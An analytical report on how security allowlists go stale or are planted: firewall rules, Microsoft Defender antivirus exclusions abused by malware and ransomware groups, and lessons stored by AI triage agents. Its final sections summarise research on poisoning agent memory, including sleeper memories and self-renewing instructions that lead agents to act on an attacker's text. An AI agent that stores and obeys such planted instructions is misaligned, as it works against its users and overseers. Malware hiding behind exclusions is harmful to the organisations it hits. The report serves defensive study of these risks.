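Even harmless rules make harmful ones harder to find. Because of a stale rule, the Munich firewall treated one group of outside internet addresses differently from the rest of the internet for SSH, a remote login protocol. The administrator recognised and fixed the error after Diekmann's software condensed more than 4,000 rules into a small diagram of which addresses could reach which others. Performance is a weaker reason to clean up rules. Al-Shaer and colleagues object to the extra work redundant rules cause, but Haerens cites earlier research suggesting that the size of a rule base has little to do with a firewall's speed.

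### Why a hit counter can't settle the matter

Many firewalls count how often traffic matches each rule. A count of zero doesn't prove that a rule is dead, because a rule that somebody needs on only one day a year also shows zero most of the time. If an administrator looks at the last 90 days, the chance that the period includes that day is 90/365, or about 25 per cent. At a six-monthly review it is about half. A full year of counts would catch a yearly job, but would probably miss a connection to an emergency site that the company needs once every five years on average. If such emergencies strike at random, about 82 per cent of years pass without one.

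Even a small number of these rules can discourage deletion. In a hypothetical firewall with 1,000 rules, 580 are in daily use, 400 are dead and 20 are needed on one day a year. A 90-day count would show zero uses for the 400 dead rules and about 15 of the yearly ones. Deleting all 415 would be the right decision for 96 per cent of them. It would also cause about 15 failures over the following year that keeping every rule would avoid, each on a day when somebody urgently needed the connection.

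A high hit count can also mislead. A redundant rule may have thousands of hits, and so may a stale one if a forgotten machine keeps calling a service that the company meant to give up. The counter records that traffic matched the rule, not whether anybody still wants that traffic. A block rule may show zero hits only because nobody has yet tried what it forbids. In the example, the reception rule also shows zero, but deleting it would erase the only sign that somebody wanted the reception computer kept out. The right fix is to move the rule to the top.

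Software can identify rules that can never match from their text alone. This is better evidence than a counter because it doesn't depend on how long traffic is measured. Diekmann found such a rule on the Munich firewall, then set it to record matches and saw none for months, so the administrators could remove it. Software can't do the same for an ordinary unused rule, because the text doesn't show whether anyone will send matching traffic later.

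### How far the comparison with learned allowlists goes

Some security tools build their own allowlists from the activity they observe or from analysts' corrections, as a triage agent does with its lessons. The firewall studies did not cover such tools, so they can only suggest how learned entries might build up. Learned entries most resemble firewall rules in how they begin and why they stay. Each is added to stop an immediate nuisance, and nothing draws attention to it once the reason for it is gone.

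Deleting a firewall rule that is still needed stops somebody's work, but deleting a lesson too early only brings back a false alarm, which an analyst can close in a few minutes. An organisation can therefore let lessons lapse far more freely than firewall rules, unless the tool also blocks whatever it doesn't recognise. In that case, a lapsed lesson causes an outage just as a missing firewall rule does.

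Learned entries are also harder to analyse. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) points out that software can detect shadowed and redundant firewall rules because addresses and ports take a finite range of values. A lesson written in ordinary language has no such boundaries, so software can't prove that it covers every alert another lesson covers when the agent judges similarity afresh each time.

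A usage count would also be less informative, because an agent retrieves a lesson even for alerts that only resemble the original one. It could keep retrieving a lesson about the old backup program for alerts about the program's successor, or about malware that behaves like either of them.

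## What happens when antivirus exclusions outlive their reason, or attackers write them?

Malware can avoid antivirus scans by using an exclusion that is no longer needed or one that an intruder has added. Both problems are well documented for Microsoft Defender Antivirus, which comes with Windows.

### What each kind of exclusion switches off

Defender accepts four kinds of exclusion, including path, extension and IP address exclusions. A path exclusion covers a single file or everything beneath a folder. An extension exclusion is usually much broader because it covers every file of a given type anywhere on the machine. According to Huntress, an IP address exclusion stops Defender from inspecting network traffic from that address.

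If an administrator adds a process exclusion for backup.exe, real-time protection ignores the files that backup.exe opens, but not backup.exe itself, which needs a path exclusion. Quick, full and on-demand scans still examine the opened files, according to Microsoft's *Exclusions overview*. Microsoft also warns that network protection, which blocks connections to dangerous sites, can no longer inspect the excluded program's traffic, and that attack surface reduction rules, which block behaviour typical of attacks, no longer apply to it.

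Administrators can add exclusions on the machine itself, through the Windows Security app or a script. They can also deploy them to many machines through Group Policy, Configuration Manager or Intune, Microsoft's central management tools. Exclusions from Group Policy appear in the app on each machine, but Microsoft notes that changes made in the app don't appear in the Group Policy lists. Someone who reviews only the Group Policy lists will therefore miss exclusions that a local administrator or an intruder has added in the app. Windows Server 2016 and later also apply automatic exclusions, which neither the app nor PowerShell (Windows' scripting tool) displays.

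Microsoft's steps for creating an exclusion don't include setting an end date. In Intune, the administrator writes one name and one description for a whole policy, so there is no separate field for recording why each path is excluded.

Some exclusions never work. Defender runs under the system account, so an exclusion that uses Windows' shorthand for "the current user's folder" doesn't cover any real user's files. The false alarm continues, and the administrator may add a broader exclusion without deleting the useless one. Microsoft suggests testing an exclusion with the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus products are designed to detect. If Defender reports the file, the exclusion isn't working. The test can't show whether anyone still needs the exclusion.

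### What Microsoft advises against

Microsoft says customers generally shouldn't need to add their own exclusions. It advises against adding one just because something might cause trouble later, and recommends reviewing exclusions periodically and recording why each one exists.

Microsoft's *Virus scanning recommendations for Enterprise computers that are running Windows*, last revised in May 2025, describes exclusions as a last resort for slow or unstable machines. Microsoft advises administrators to first update the antivirus, report the false positive to the antivirus vendor and check that they haven't set the product to an aggressive mode. If they still need exclusions, it recommends applying them temporarily to see how the system behaves.

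The advice doesn't say how long "temporarily" is, and some of it supports permanent exclusions. Microsoft says antivirus software should not scan certain Windows security databases, because scanning can corrupt them. An administrator who accepts this has no reason to remove the exclusion later. Exclusions meant as experiments therefore end up in the same list as those meant to be permanent, with nothing to tell them apart.

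Microsoft's *Common mistakes to avoid when defining exclusions* lists folders, file types and processes that customers should not exclude, even if they trust them. The folders include the whole C: drive, C:\Users and the temporary folders, where malicious files often land. The file types include programs, scripts and compressed archives. The processes include PowerShell, Word and Outlook, because attackers use them. Microsoft also advises excluding a file by its full path, since malware can copy a trusted file's name.

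Microsoft's list of folders not to exclude also includes C:\Program Files\Contoso, where Contoso is a fictional name standing for any software company. Microsoft prefers excluding one named file inside that folder. Vendors often ask customers to exclude the whole folder anyway, as Kaseya does with C:\PCBP.

### The Exchange exclusions that Microsoft withdrew

Microsoft itself had recommended the exclusions that became outdated on Exchange, its mail server software. For years it told administrators to exclude certain folders, processes and file types on Exchange servers from both scheduled and real-time antivirus scans. The long list in Microsoft's *Running Windows antivirus software on Exchange servers* includes temporary voicemail files and a folder of compressed files for the web version of Outlook. Many organisations excluded Exchange's folders to keep their servers fast.

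On 23 February 2023 the Exchange team reversed part of this advice. Microsoft's *Update on the Exchange Server Antivirus Exclusions* (2023) told customers to remove four exclusions:

- the Temporary ASP.NET Files folder, where Microsoft's framework for web applications keeps compiled pages
- the Inetsrv folder, which holds the program files of IIS, the Windows web server
- the process w3wp.exe, which runs web applications for IIS
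- the process PowerShell.exe

Microsoft said that keeping the exclusions could prevent the antivirus from detecting web shells and backdoor modules, which it called the most common security issues. A web shell is a script that an intruder leaves on a web server and controls through ordinary web requests. A backdoor module is a malicious add-on to the web server itself.

The exclusions could hide web shells and malicious modules from Defender. When an intruder requests the web shell's page, w3wp.exe opens the script and the framework stores a compiled copy in the temporary folder. If the process is excluded, real-time protection ignores the script when w3wp.exe opens it. If the folder is excluded, scheduled scans also skip the compiled copy. A malicious module saved in Inetsrv would escape both real-time protection and scheduled scans.

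HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, linked the new advice to attacks that had used malicious IIS extensions and modules to keep access to unpatched Exchange servers. It said more than 60,000 servers exposed to the internet were still vulnerable to one known set of Exchange flaws in January 2023. Neither HKCERT nor Microsoft reported how many compromised servers had the four exclusions, or how often an exclusion had hidden anything.

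Microsoft tested removing the exclusions on Exchange Server 2019, with the latest updates and Defender as the antivirus, and found no effect on performance or stability. It believed the removal was also safe on Exchange Server 2016 and 2013 but didn't say it had tested those versions. It told customers who ran into trouble to restore the exclusions and report the problem. Microsoft didn't say when the exclusions had stopped being necessary, so the time they stayed in place after that can't be calculated.

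An administrator would have struggled to discover this alone. Exchange was still installed and the excluded processes ran every day, so all four exclusions would have passed a check on whether the software was in use. A reviewer who looked up the reason for them would have found Microsoft's recommendation. Finding out meant removing an exclusion and watching the server, which few people would try on a company's mail system unless the vendor encouraged it.

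The new advice also didn't remove any exclusions by itself, so each customer had to read it and edit the list. Microsoft still recommends auditing antivirus exclusions on Exchange servers, and offers two partial safeguards for customers who can't remove them. A quick scan covers Exchange's own folders and files despite the exclusions. Since June 2021, Exchange has also worked with the Antimalware Scan Interface, which lets programs pass content to the antivirus for checking.

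Other Microsoft teams continued to recommend some of the same exclusions. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Certain folders may have to be excluded from antivirus scanning* still listed the Temporary ASP.NET Files folder for several versions of SharePoint, its document-sharing server, Inetsrv for a related workflow product, and w3wp.exe for Office Online Server. Microsoft's *Folders to exclude from antivirus scanning in ASP.NET applications* also recommends excluding the temporary folder. The Exchange team tested only Exchange, so the other products may still need these exclusions. But a company that applies one list to all its servers could restore the exclusions that the Exchange team told it to remove from its Exchange servers. Microsoft warns against sharing one list across different server workloads.

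### Exclusions that vendors ask for

An exclusion can also help an attacker while its reason still holds. On 2 July 2021, criminals working with the REvil ransomware group attacked customers of Kaseya VSA, a product IT companies use to manage their clients' computers. They used a previously unknown flaw to take over VSA servers, then sent a malicious update to the computers those servers managed. Sophos' *Independence Day* (2021) reconstructs what happened next.

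Kaseya required customers to exclude the folders of its management program from antivirus scans, including the working folder for updates. The malicious update put an encoded file in that folder, decoded it there into a program known as a dropper, and ran it. Sophos says the exclusions let the attackers deploy the dropper without scrutiny. The dropper then placed an old, genuine Microsoft program and a malicious library in C:\Windows. The Microsoft program loaded the library, which encrypted the victim's files.

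The exclusion was one of several things that helped the attackers. The update came through a channel that customers trusted, and the attackers also tried to turn off Defender's real-time protection and other features before they ran the dropper. Security software could still detect the attack despite the exclusion. Sophos, which sells antivirus software, reports that a number of products detected the ransomware itself, and that its own protection against file encryption ignores folder exclusions. Sophos doesn't estimate how many victims would have escaped without the exclusions.

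None of the usual limits would have removed this exclusion beforehand. The software was genuine and in daily use, and the vendor still required the exclusion, so customers would have had good reason to renew it if it had expired after 30 days. A narrower exclusion would have helped more, because the danger came from exempting a folder where an automatic process writes new files and runs them. Sophos draws the same lesson.

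SolarWinds, another maker of management software, also published a list of antivirus exclusions for its Orion products. In December 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had added a backdoor called SUNBURST to Orion updates. By April 2021, SolarWinds had replaced the list with a notice that the article was under internal review, as a customer recorded in *Any updates files and directories to exclude from antivirus scanning for Orion*. By January 2025, SolarWinds' *Files and directories to exclude from antivirus scanning for Orion Platform products* (2018) described exclusions as not necessary and advised organisations to assess files before excluding them.

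The evidence doesn't establish that exclusions helped SUNBURST. MITRE ATT&CK's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) describes SUNBURST as trying to disable security services and doesn't mention exclusions. The SolarWinds case is better evidence of how advice goes out of date. A customer who copied the list in 2018 and never checked the article again could still have exclusions that the vendor now considers unnecessary.

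### Malware that writes its own exclusions

Malware has added its own Defender exclusions since at least 2019. In September of that year, Bisson (2019) described a new version of the Gootkit malware that checked whether Defender was running. If it was, Gootkit bypassed the Windows prompt for administrator rights and excluded the path of its own program. *Windows Defender Exclusion Registry Key* (BarryShooshooga and Bencherchali, 2019), a Sigma detection rule dated less than seven weeks later, cites the Gootkit case.

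WhisperGate, destructive malware used against Ukrainian organisations in January 2022, excluded the entire C: drive from antivirus scanning. Huntress also lists a 2024 case involving Muddled Libra, a criminal group, but doesn't describe what the group excluded.

Microsoft's *Storm-1175 focuses gaze on vulnerable web-facing assets in high-tempo Medusa ransomware operations* (2026) describes a criminal group that has also excluded the C: drive from antivirus scans, which let its programs run without triggering alerts. Storm-1175 breaks in through recently disclosed flaws in internet-facing systems, and its recent victims include many healthcare organisations. Ticong's *Hackers Abuse Microsoft Defender Exclusions to Hide Malware* (October 2026) reported that attackers were still abusing exclusions.

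MITRE's catalogue has nine entries for malware that adds Defender exclusions, including WhisperGate. The exclusions range from a single program to a whole drive.

| Malware or group | What it excludes | On Microsoft's list of exclusions to avoid? |
|---|---|---|
| WhisperGate, Raspberry Robin, Storm-1175 | The whole main drive | Yes |
| BlackByte ransomware | All .js and .exe files | Yes |
| Vidar | All .exe, .dll and .bat files | Yes |
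| Gootkit, QakBot, XLoader | Its own program files | Depends on the folder |
| StrongPity | The folders it uses | Depends on the folder |

An organisation could catch the first three rows by comparing each new exclusion with Microsoft's list, without working out who added it or why. Hardly anybody has a legitimate need to exclude every program on a computer. A narrow exclusion is harder to judge, because an intruder can put malware in a folder with an ordinary-looking name.

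Attackers have also used this technique on an integrity checker, a tool that looks for altered files. MITRE records intruders who changed files on Ivanti's remote-access appliances and edited the checker's exclusion list so that it would overlook the changes.

### Exclusions that administrators can't see

Attackers can also look for existing exclusions. *Microsoft Defender weakness lets hackers bypass malware detection* (Ilascu, 2022) reported that lax permissions on two versions of Windows 10 let attackers learn which locations Defender skipped and plant malware there. Some users said the weakness had existed for at least eight years.

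Microsoft's *Tamper resiliency* recommends a Microsoft Defender setting that hides the exclusion list from local administrators, to keep attackers from discovering existing exclusions. A US defence security checklist requires the setting, and a machine without it fails the check in the February 2026 version given in STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender AV must control whether exclusions are visible to Local Admins* (2026).

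The setting hides the list of exclusions but leaves them in place, so an attacker can turn it on to conceal a planted exclusion. Huntress found that once it was on, the usual PowerShell query showed no exclusions, even to Windows' own system account. MITRE recommends that query for finding unexpected exclusions, so an administrator who follows the advice on such a machine could mistake a hidden list for an empty one.

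When Huntress tested the setting that hides exclusions, administrators could still read them in the registry, where Windows stores its settings. Microsoft's *MC1227621* (2026) announced that this would stop working from March 2026 on devices managed through Defender for Endpoint configuration management, and told customers to use Microsoft's PowerShell tools instead. On a device with both this change and the hiding setting, a local administrator may have no easy way to list the exclusions. The notice doesn't cover this combination.

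Hiding the exclusion list on a machine helps the defender mainly when only the central team can add to it. That team already has the full list, and hiding the local copy keeps intruders from reading it. If local additions still take effect, an attacker can add an exclusion that is missing from the central list and also hidden on the machine.

### Keeping intruders from changing the list

Logging changes is the least disruptive defence. Huntress records changes to exclusions in the registry because every method of adding one writes there, and it alerts when somebody turns on the setting that hides exclusions. That alert is much less useful in an organisation that follows the defence checklist, because the setting is already on. Security products that read exclusion values from the registry have to adapt to Microsoft's 2026 change.

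A product that detects a new exclusion may still not rate it as urgent. Palo Alto Networks' *New addition to Windows Defender exclusion list* describes a low-severity alert. That rating is understandable, since administrators probably add most exclusions as part of their job, but a low-severity alert may wait for days in a queue of thousands.

Microsoft has a stronger control, DisableLocalAdminMerge, which makes Defender ignore local exclusions and apply only those from central policy. *Intune discover Defender AV exclusions using proactive remediation* (2023) explains why organisations hesitate to use it, even though it had existed for almost a decade. Turning it on removes every local exclusion, so those that IT teams have added over the years and still need disappear along with the stale and planted ones. Somebody first has to find the needed ones and add them to the central policy, which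 takes more work the longer the neglected list is.

An intruder with administrator rights may try to turn the control off again. *Can we block the addition of local Microsoft Defender Antivirus exclusions?* (2022), by the security company NVISO, reported after research and laboratory tests that stopping administrators from adding exclusions might not be easy. Group Policy is a weak point because Windows keeps a copy of the policy on each machine. Huntress found that an attacker can add an exclusion to that copy, and that the exclusion takes effect after a restart.

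Microsoft closed much of this gap in January 2023, about six weeks after NVISO's article, by extending tamper protection to exclusions. This feature stops programs and people on a machine from changing Defender's settings. *Introducing tamper protection for exclusions* (Bregman, 2023) explains that Defender then ignores any exclusion that doesn't come from Intune, so an intruder's attempt to add one has no effect. Defender also protects the setting that blocks local additions.

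A company can have tamper protection on and still have unprotected exclusions. According to Microsoft's *Tamper protection is preventing my security team from managing a device*, exclusions are protected only if the device has a recent enough version of Defender, local merging is off, and the organisation manages both the device and its exclusions through Intune. Many organisations don't manage them that way. Bregman expected the change to have little impact, but one reader replied that it was causing problems for people without Intune. Another listed laptops and servers, managed jointly by Intune and Configuration Manager, on which the protection was not active.

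### What remains after a clean-up

Removing malware probably leaves its exclusion in place unless somebody also restores the antivirus settings, because the exclusion is a setting separate from the malware file. Elastic's *Microsoft Windows Defender Tampering* lists these as separate response steps, first restoring Defender's configuration and then running a full scan that may find other parts of the malware.

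Defender's full scans skip excluded paths, so a responder who scans before checking for exclusions may get a clean result from a machine that still has malware in the excluded folder. If the responder removes the visible malware but overlooks the exclusion, the next intruder can use the same folder. An exclusion for the whole C: drive would leave almost everything on the machine unscanned.

We can't tell from Elastic's steps how often responders miss an exclusion or how long a missed one survives. It is equally unclear how many stale exclusions ordinary companies have. Huntress says exclusions were used more than it had expected, but publishes no counts. MITRE's catalogue lists which malware has used a technique, but not how many machines it affected. These accounts show that exclusions go stale and that attackers plant them, but they don't support a percentage like those for Sigma rules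 or source code.

### Why expiry does little against an intruder

A time limit would have helped most with the Exchange exclusions. If they had lapsed, some administrators would have seen their servers run normally without them and might have left them off before Microsoft changed its advice. Others would have renewed the exclusions automatically because Microsoft still recommended them.

The usual expiry limits are far too slow to stop an attacker from using a planted exclusion. Storm-1175 has gone from breaking in to deploying ransomware in as little as one day, and many of its attacks took five or six. If the group added an exclusion on the day it broke in, a 30-day limit would not remove it until at least 24 days after the ransomware ran.

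A one-day limit would give defenders more chances to notice an intruder who needs an exclusion for several days. Over five days, the intruder would have to add it five times. If the defenders have an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing each addition, their chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. But the intruder can wait and add the exclusion just before running the ransomware, which takes only one addition. A one-day limit would also make a planted exclusion much harder to spot, because a company with 1,000 needed exclusions would make 1,000 legitimate renewals a day.

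An intruder who can add an exclusion can usually add it again when it expires. A time limit that restarts with each use is even weaker, because malware could renew the exclusion just by running. Expiry therefore limits an intruder only if the intruder can't write or renew the entry, and the same is true of agent memories.

Defender's troubleshooting mode lets an administrator temporarily lift tamper protection on one device to make a change it blocks. When the mode ends, Defender returns the protected settings to their configured state. An exclusion added in this mode only to install a backup program would then disappear without anyone having to remember to remove it, provided that tamper protection covers exclusions on that device.

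The limit is only as reliable as the central configuration. An intruder who gains control of the management tools can change the settings that every device returns to. In some networks, Storm-1175 has gained enough access to spread ransomware through Group Policy.

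## How long do agents keep what they learn, and how long can a planted memory act?

Microsoft's documentation gives no time limit for the lessons that analysts teach its Security Alert Triage Agent. As of May 2026, a lesson stays in use until an administrator rejects it or removes the agent. In experiments on other agents, planted memories still influenced the agents after the session that created them, but these experiments covered only one follow-up session or about 20 rounds of work, far short of weeks or months.

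Microsoft used to call this program the Phishing Triage Agent. It starts work on an email alert, the kind analysts can teach it about, when an employee reports an email as malicious. If the agent classifies the email as harmless, it closes the alert. Otherwise it leaves the incident open for an analyst. Before using the agent, an organisation has to switch off any suppressions that would resolve those alerts before the agent could, so the lessons analysts give the agent partly replace suppressions.

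### From a correction to a lesson

Suppose an employee reports a genuine email from Contoso, Microsoft's fictional company, and the agent wrongly classifies it as phishing. The analyst corrects the classification and writes a reason, for example that Contoso.com is the firm's authorised file-sharing provider. If the analyst only saves this, the reason goes into an audit list and doesn't affect later alerts. To teach the agent, the analyst also has to tick a box and ask for an evaluation of the feedback.

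The agent then turns the reason into a lesson and shows the analyst the wording. The evaluation also checks whether the reason is relevant to the email and whether it conflicts with earlier feedback on a similar one. Microsoft recommends specific reasons, such as ones that name Contoso.com rather than "authorized providers". A specific lesson is less likely to cover the wrong emails, but it goes out of date sooner. This one is true only while the firm uses Contoso.

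If the wording is right, the analyst saves the lesson to the agent's memory. Microsoft's steps don't require a second person to approve the lesson. An analyst can give feedback only once per alert.

When a similar email arrives, the agent retrieves the lesson and uses it as supporting evidence. Unlike a suppression, a lesson only makes one verdict more likely, so the agent can still catch an obviously malicious email from Contoso.com. But a lesson's effect is hard to determine, because doing so requires running the same alert with and without it.

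### How a lesson ends

Each item on the agent's feedback page has one of three statuses. "In use" means the agent has stored a lesson and applies it. "Conflict" means the feedback contradicted earlier feedback. "Not in use" covers feedback that the analyst never offered for teaching, feedback that the agent couldn't turn into a lesson, and lessons that an administrator later rejected. A reviewer has to open an item's details to see why it isn't in use.

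The page also shows who gave the feedback, when, and about which alert, so a lesson has much better provenance than an entry in a bare list of antivirus exclusions. However, the details Microsoft lists don't include when the agent last used a lesson or how often it has used it, so an administrator can't use them to find idle lessons as they could use a hit counter to find idle firewall rules.

Removing a lesson takes more authority than adding one. Only a Security Administrator can reject lessons, and only one at a time. If an intruder took over an analyst's account and saved 40 false lessons, the administrator would have to reject all 40 or remove the agent, which would delete all the feedback, including the good lessons. Microsoft does not describe any automatic recheck of alerts that the agent closed while a false lesson was in force, so the wrong verdicts can remain after the lesson is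 gone.

A lesson made in good faith can also become stale. If the firm leaves Contoso for another provider, the lesson about Contoso.com stays in use. If a criminal then shares a malicious file through a real Contoso account and an employee reports the email, the lesson counts in the email's favour.

The conflict check may expose the stale lesson if an analyst tries to teach the agent that Contoso emails are now suspicious. The evaluation then fails and identifies the earlier feedback. The analyst can either reword the new lesson until the conflict disappears or ask an administrator to reject the old one, which stays in force in the meantime. The check compares feedback only with other feedback, so it can't detect that the contract with Contoso has ended. It also runs only when an analyst disagrees with a verdict, which is less likely once the agent has closed the alert.

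Customers' feedback to the Phishing Triage Agent also carried over when Microsoft extended the agent to other kinds of alert. The only expiry date in Microsoft's instructions is for the user account that some customers set up for the agent. Microsoft advises setting that date far in the future so that the agent doesn't stop working.

Microsoft (2026) announced in November that Perception, its new set of security agents, was generally available. It said that its Triage Agent could handle about 80 per cent of alerts in a typical Defender queue. If analysts can teach that agent in the same way, one stale lesson could affect many more alerts.

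### Retention in Microsoft's other agents

Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's general office assistant, keeps memories under the same retention rules as email, chat and documents, according to an article Microsoft published in June 2026. Purview, Microsoft's data protection product, has an agent that triages alerts about possible data leaks. This agent applies an organisation's custom instructions to all future alerts, according to Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure DLP Alert Triage Agent*.

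A second Purview agent sorts alerts about risky employee behaviour, and Microsoft's documents conflict on whether it remembers customers' feedback. *Insider Risk Management* (2025) said that feedback went to Microsoft and did not enter the agent's memory. The undated *Deploy and Configure IRM Alert Triage Agent* describes the agent using feedback in later decisions about the same user and policy. The product may have changed between the two documents.

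| Product and entry | Default lifetime | Renewal | Who can delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Alert Triage Agent, lessons | None documented | None documented | A Security Administrator can reject single lessons; removing the agent deletes all feedback |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, memories | Set by the retention rules for email, chat and documents | Not established | Staff with Microsoft's compliance search tools |
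| Purview data-loss agent, custom instructions | Apply to all future alerts | Not established | Not established |
| Purview insider-risk agent, feedback | Microsoft's accounts conflict | Not established | Not established |

These are all Microsoft products, so their defaults don't tell us what other vendors' defaults are. Even where a retention rule applies, the retention period has little to do with whether a memory is still true. A company that keeps its email for seven years for legal reasons could keep a memory for seven years too.

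Microsoft's June 2026 article also sets out five principles for safe AI memory:

- An agent should store a memory only if it reflects what the user intended, and should record its source.
- Software outside the language model should control who and what can reach a memory.
- An agent should treat each retrieval as a risk decision.
- Security teams should be able to see what changed, when, why and from where.
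- Users should be able to review, edit and delete memories.

The third principle is the most relevant to how long memories last. Microsoft warns that a memory that was safe to store can become stale or altered, and wants agents to check its relevance, freshness and integrity before using it. GitHub's Copilot Memory, for instance, checks entries against the current code. None of the five principles sets a time limit.

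The triage agent does well on the first principle, because an analyst approves each lesson and the feedback page records its origin. Its instructions don't describe checking whether a lesson is still fresh when the agent retrieves it. Microsoft presents the principles as aims, so this gap doesn't break a promise.

Other agents write to memory without waiting for approval. Microsoft's *Memory system in SRE Agent preview* explains that Azure SRE Agent, which helps engineers keep cloud services running, accepts facts that users tell it to remember and documents that they upload. The agent also learns from every conversation with no manual training, according to Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge*. Automatic writing saves work, but it can also let text from outsiders into memory without anyone reading it.

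### Four ways into an agent's memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four routes by which an agent writes to its long-term memory, and explain how an attacker can use each one:

- The agent reads text that tells it to remember something, and obeys.
- The agent has a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant, and it selects the attacker's text.
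- The agent runs short of space or ends a session, and includes the attacker's text in its summary of what happened.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, including a step that the attacker supplied.

They tested these routes with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, on two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the language model GPT-OSS-120B. In each case, the agent carried out an ordinary task that exposed it to the attacker's text. The researchers checked the agent's memory for the planted instruction, then opened a new session and gave the agent a related task.

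OpenClaw stored the planted instruction in 34 per cent of cases on average, and HERMES in 67 per cent. Once stored, the instruction changed OpenClaw's behaviour in the follow-up session 17 per cent of the time and HERMES's 65 per cent. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 5 per cent against OpenClaw and 43 per cent against HERMES.

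Dash and colleagues attribute much of this gap to how the agents load their memories. HERMES copies its memory into its instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it calls a search tool. So if a use-renewed TTL counted loading as use, a planted memory in HERMES would never expire as long as somebody kept using the agent.

Procedures may become harder to remove over time. HERMES revises its stored procedures after running them and treats every step that ran without an error as sound. Dash and colleagues argue that later steps can come to depend on a planted one, but they did not measure this over repeated runs because each test had only one follow-up session.

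They also tested four existing filters for hostile instructions in incoming text. The best one caught 84 per cent of attacks with recognisable signs, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5 per cent of those disguised as ordinary facts or past experiences. An analyst's lesson is usually an ordinary fact too, such as which company provides file sharing, so if an attacker planted a false one, a filter would have few signs to detect.

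The documented way to add a memory to Microsoft's triage agent is through an analyst, so an outsider would have to mislead the analyst or take over the analyst's account. These results therefore don't show a vulnerability in that agent.

### Planted memories that wait for a related task

A planted memory may do nothing until the agent works on the subject it concerns. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested this attack, which they call sleeper memory poisoning, on six language models. The attacker controlled a document that the assistant read, but couldn't see the assistant's memory or take part in later conversations.

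The first stage used 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. When the assistants managed their own memories, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8 per cent of the false preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2 per cent. For memories meant to change how an agent uses its tools, the rates were 91.5 and 6.5 per cent. The researchers also took attacks that had already succeeded and tried them on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, where each assistant stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts.

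In the second stage, the researchers mixed 400 planted memories with harmless ones and opened a new session for each planted memory. Half of the new tasks were related to the planted memory and half were not. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve. The ranges below cover the six models.

| Measure | Related task | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|
| Memory retrieved, conversations | 90–95% | 3–8% |
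| Memory retrieved, tasks with tools | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Retrieved memory acted on, conversations | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Retrieved memory acted on, tasks with tools | 60–89% | 6–17% |

Measured across every stage from the document to the changed behaviour, the attack succeeded in 41 to 74 per cent of related conversations, 3 to 66 per cent of related tasks with tools, and at most 5 per cent of unrelated tasks.

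Even a low risk per unrelated task can add up if the memory lasts. With GPT-5.4, the assistant retrieved a planted memory in 13 per cent of unrelated tasks with tools and acted on 14 per cent of those it retrieved, or about 1.8 per cent of tasks overall. If every task carried the same independent risk, the chance that the assistant would act on the memory at least once in 100 tasks would be 1 − 0.982¹⁰⁰, or about 84 per cent. The real figure could be much lower, because some memories may never match anything a particular user does. Pulipaka and colleagues tested only one new session per memory, so they did not measure how the risk builds up.

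A triage agent is probably closer to the "related" column, because it handles the same few kinds of alert all day and a memory about one of them is often relevant. An attacker who knows what the memory covers can also send an email that matches it.

### Memories that renew themselves

Some memory systems automatically discard old text. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Zombie Agents* how an attacker can still keep an instruction in memory by planting text that makes the agent store it again. They tested this on web-browsing agents using Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, and averaged the results over three runs.

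In the first design, the agent's memory was a rolling window that dropped the oldest text as new text arrived. The agent encountered the attacker's web page during three rounds of work, then did 20 rounds of unrelated tasks. Ordinary planted instructions disappeared once the window had filled. Self-renewing instructions remained in every round because they sent the agent back to the attacker's page, and the agent copied the text into memory again.

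The second design used a searchable database of 3,000 entries, and the exposure lasted 300 rounds instead of three. The agent stored about 240 copies of the self-renewing text, compared with about 100 for ordinary attacks. During the 20 unrelated rounds that followed, about 23 of the 50 memories it retrieved were planted.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, object that the database attack needs hundreds of repeated writes and that simple deduplication would defeat it. This is a good reason to doubt that the database result would carry over to better-designed products. But Yang and colleagues varied the wording around the instruction, so a check for exact duplicates might miss many copies. The objection also doesn't apply to the rolling window, where three rounds of exposure were enough.

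Torres and colleagues' own attack reaches personal assistants through email. Across five agents and four models, the agents stored the planted content about 98 per cent of the time, and it later influenced them about 60 per cent of the time. Microsoft's triage agent also reads hostile emails, but according to the documentation it stores a lesson only after an analyst approves it.

Self-renewal weakens both a fixed TTL and one that resets on use. Suppose every entry expires after seven days and the agent writes a new copy of the planted text each day. Each copy expires on time, but about seven are always active. A limit would work better if it ran from when the text first entered memory, but the system would then have to recognise reworded copies and trace them to their origin. Blocking the attacker's web page should also stop the renewal, at least if the agent must reread the page to make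 each copy.

The attack's success rate depended heavily on how the agent stored its experience. The attack succeeded in about 77 per cent of rounds when the agent kept its raw history, about 12 per cent when it stored its own reflections, and between 3 and 15 per cent when it condensed its experience into general guidance. The triage agent might similarly remove hostile wording when it turns feedback into a lesson, although Yang and colleagues did not test that agent. They don't regard rewriting as a sufficient defence, because whatever survives can become a permanent rule.

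In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted false records of successful past tasks and measured what share of the memories retrieved for later queries were planted. That share shows how prominent planted memories become in retrieval, but not how long they last.

### Rounds of work and months of use

Both Microsoft's June 2026 article and Yang and colleagues' paper describe invented scenarios in which a planted memory acts days after the agent first read the hostile text. The experiments don't measure the delay in days. If one round of work is one alert, a triage agent that handles 1,000 alerts a day would complete 20 rounds in about 29 minutes.

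None of these experiments follows a planted memory in a working security agent over months. In such an agent, the memory could disappear sooner than the laboratory results suggest, because new memories would compete with it for retrieval, repeated summarising might gradually erase it, and the vendor might replace the model. It could also do more harm than those results suggest, because a memory that survives for months has thousands more chances to act and to renew itself.

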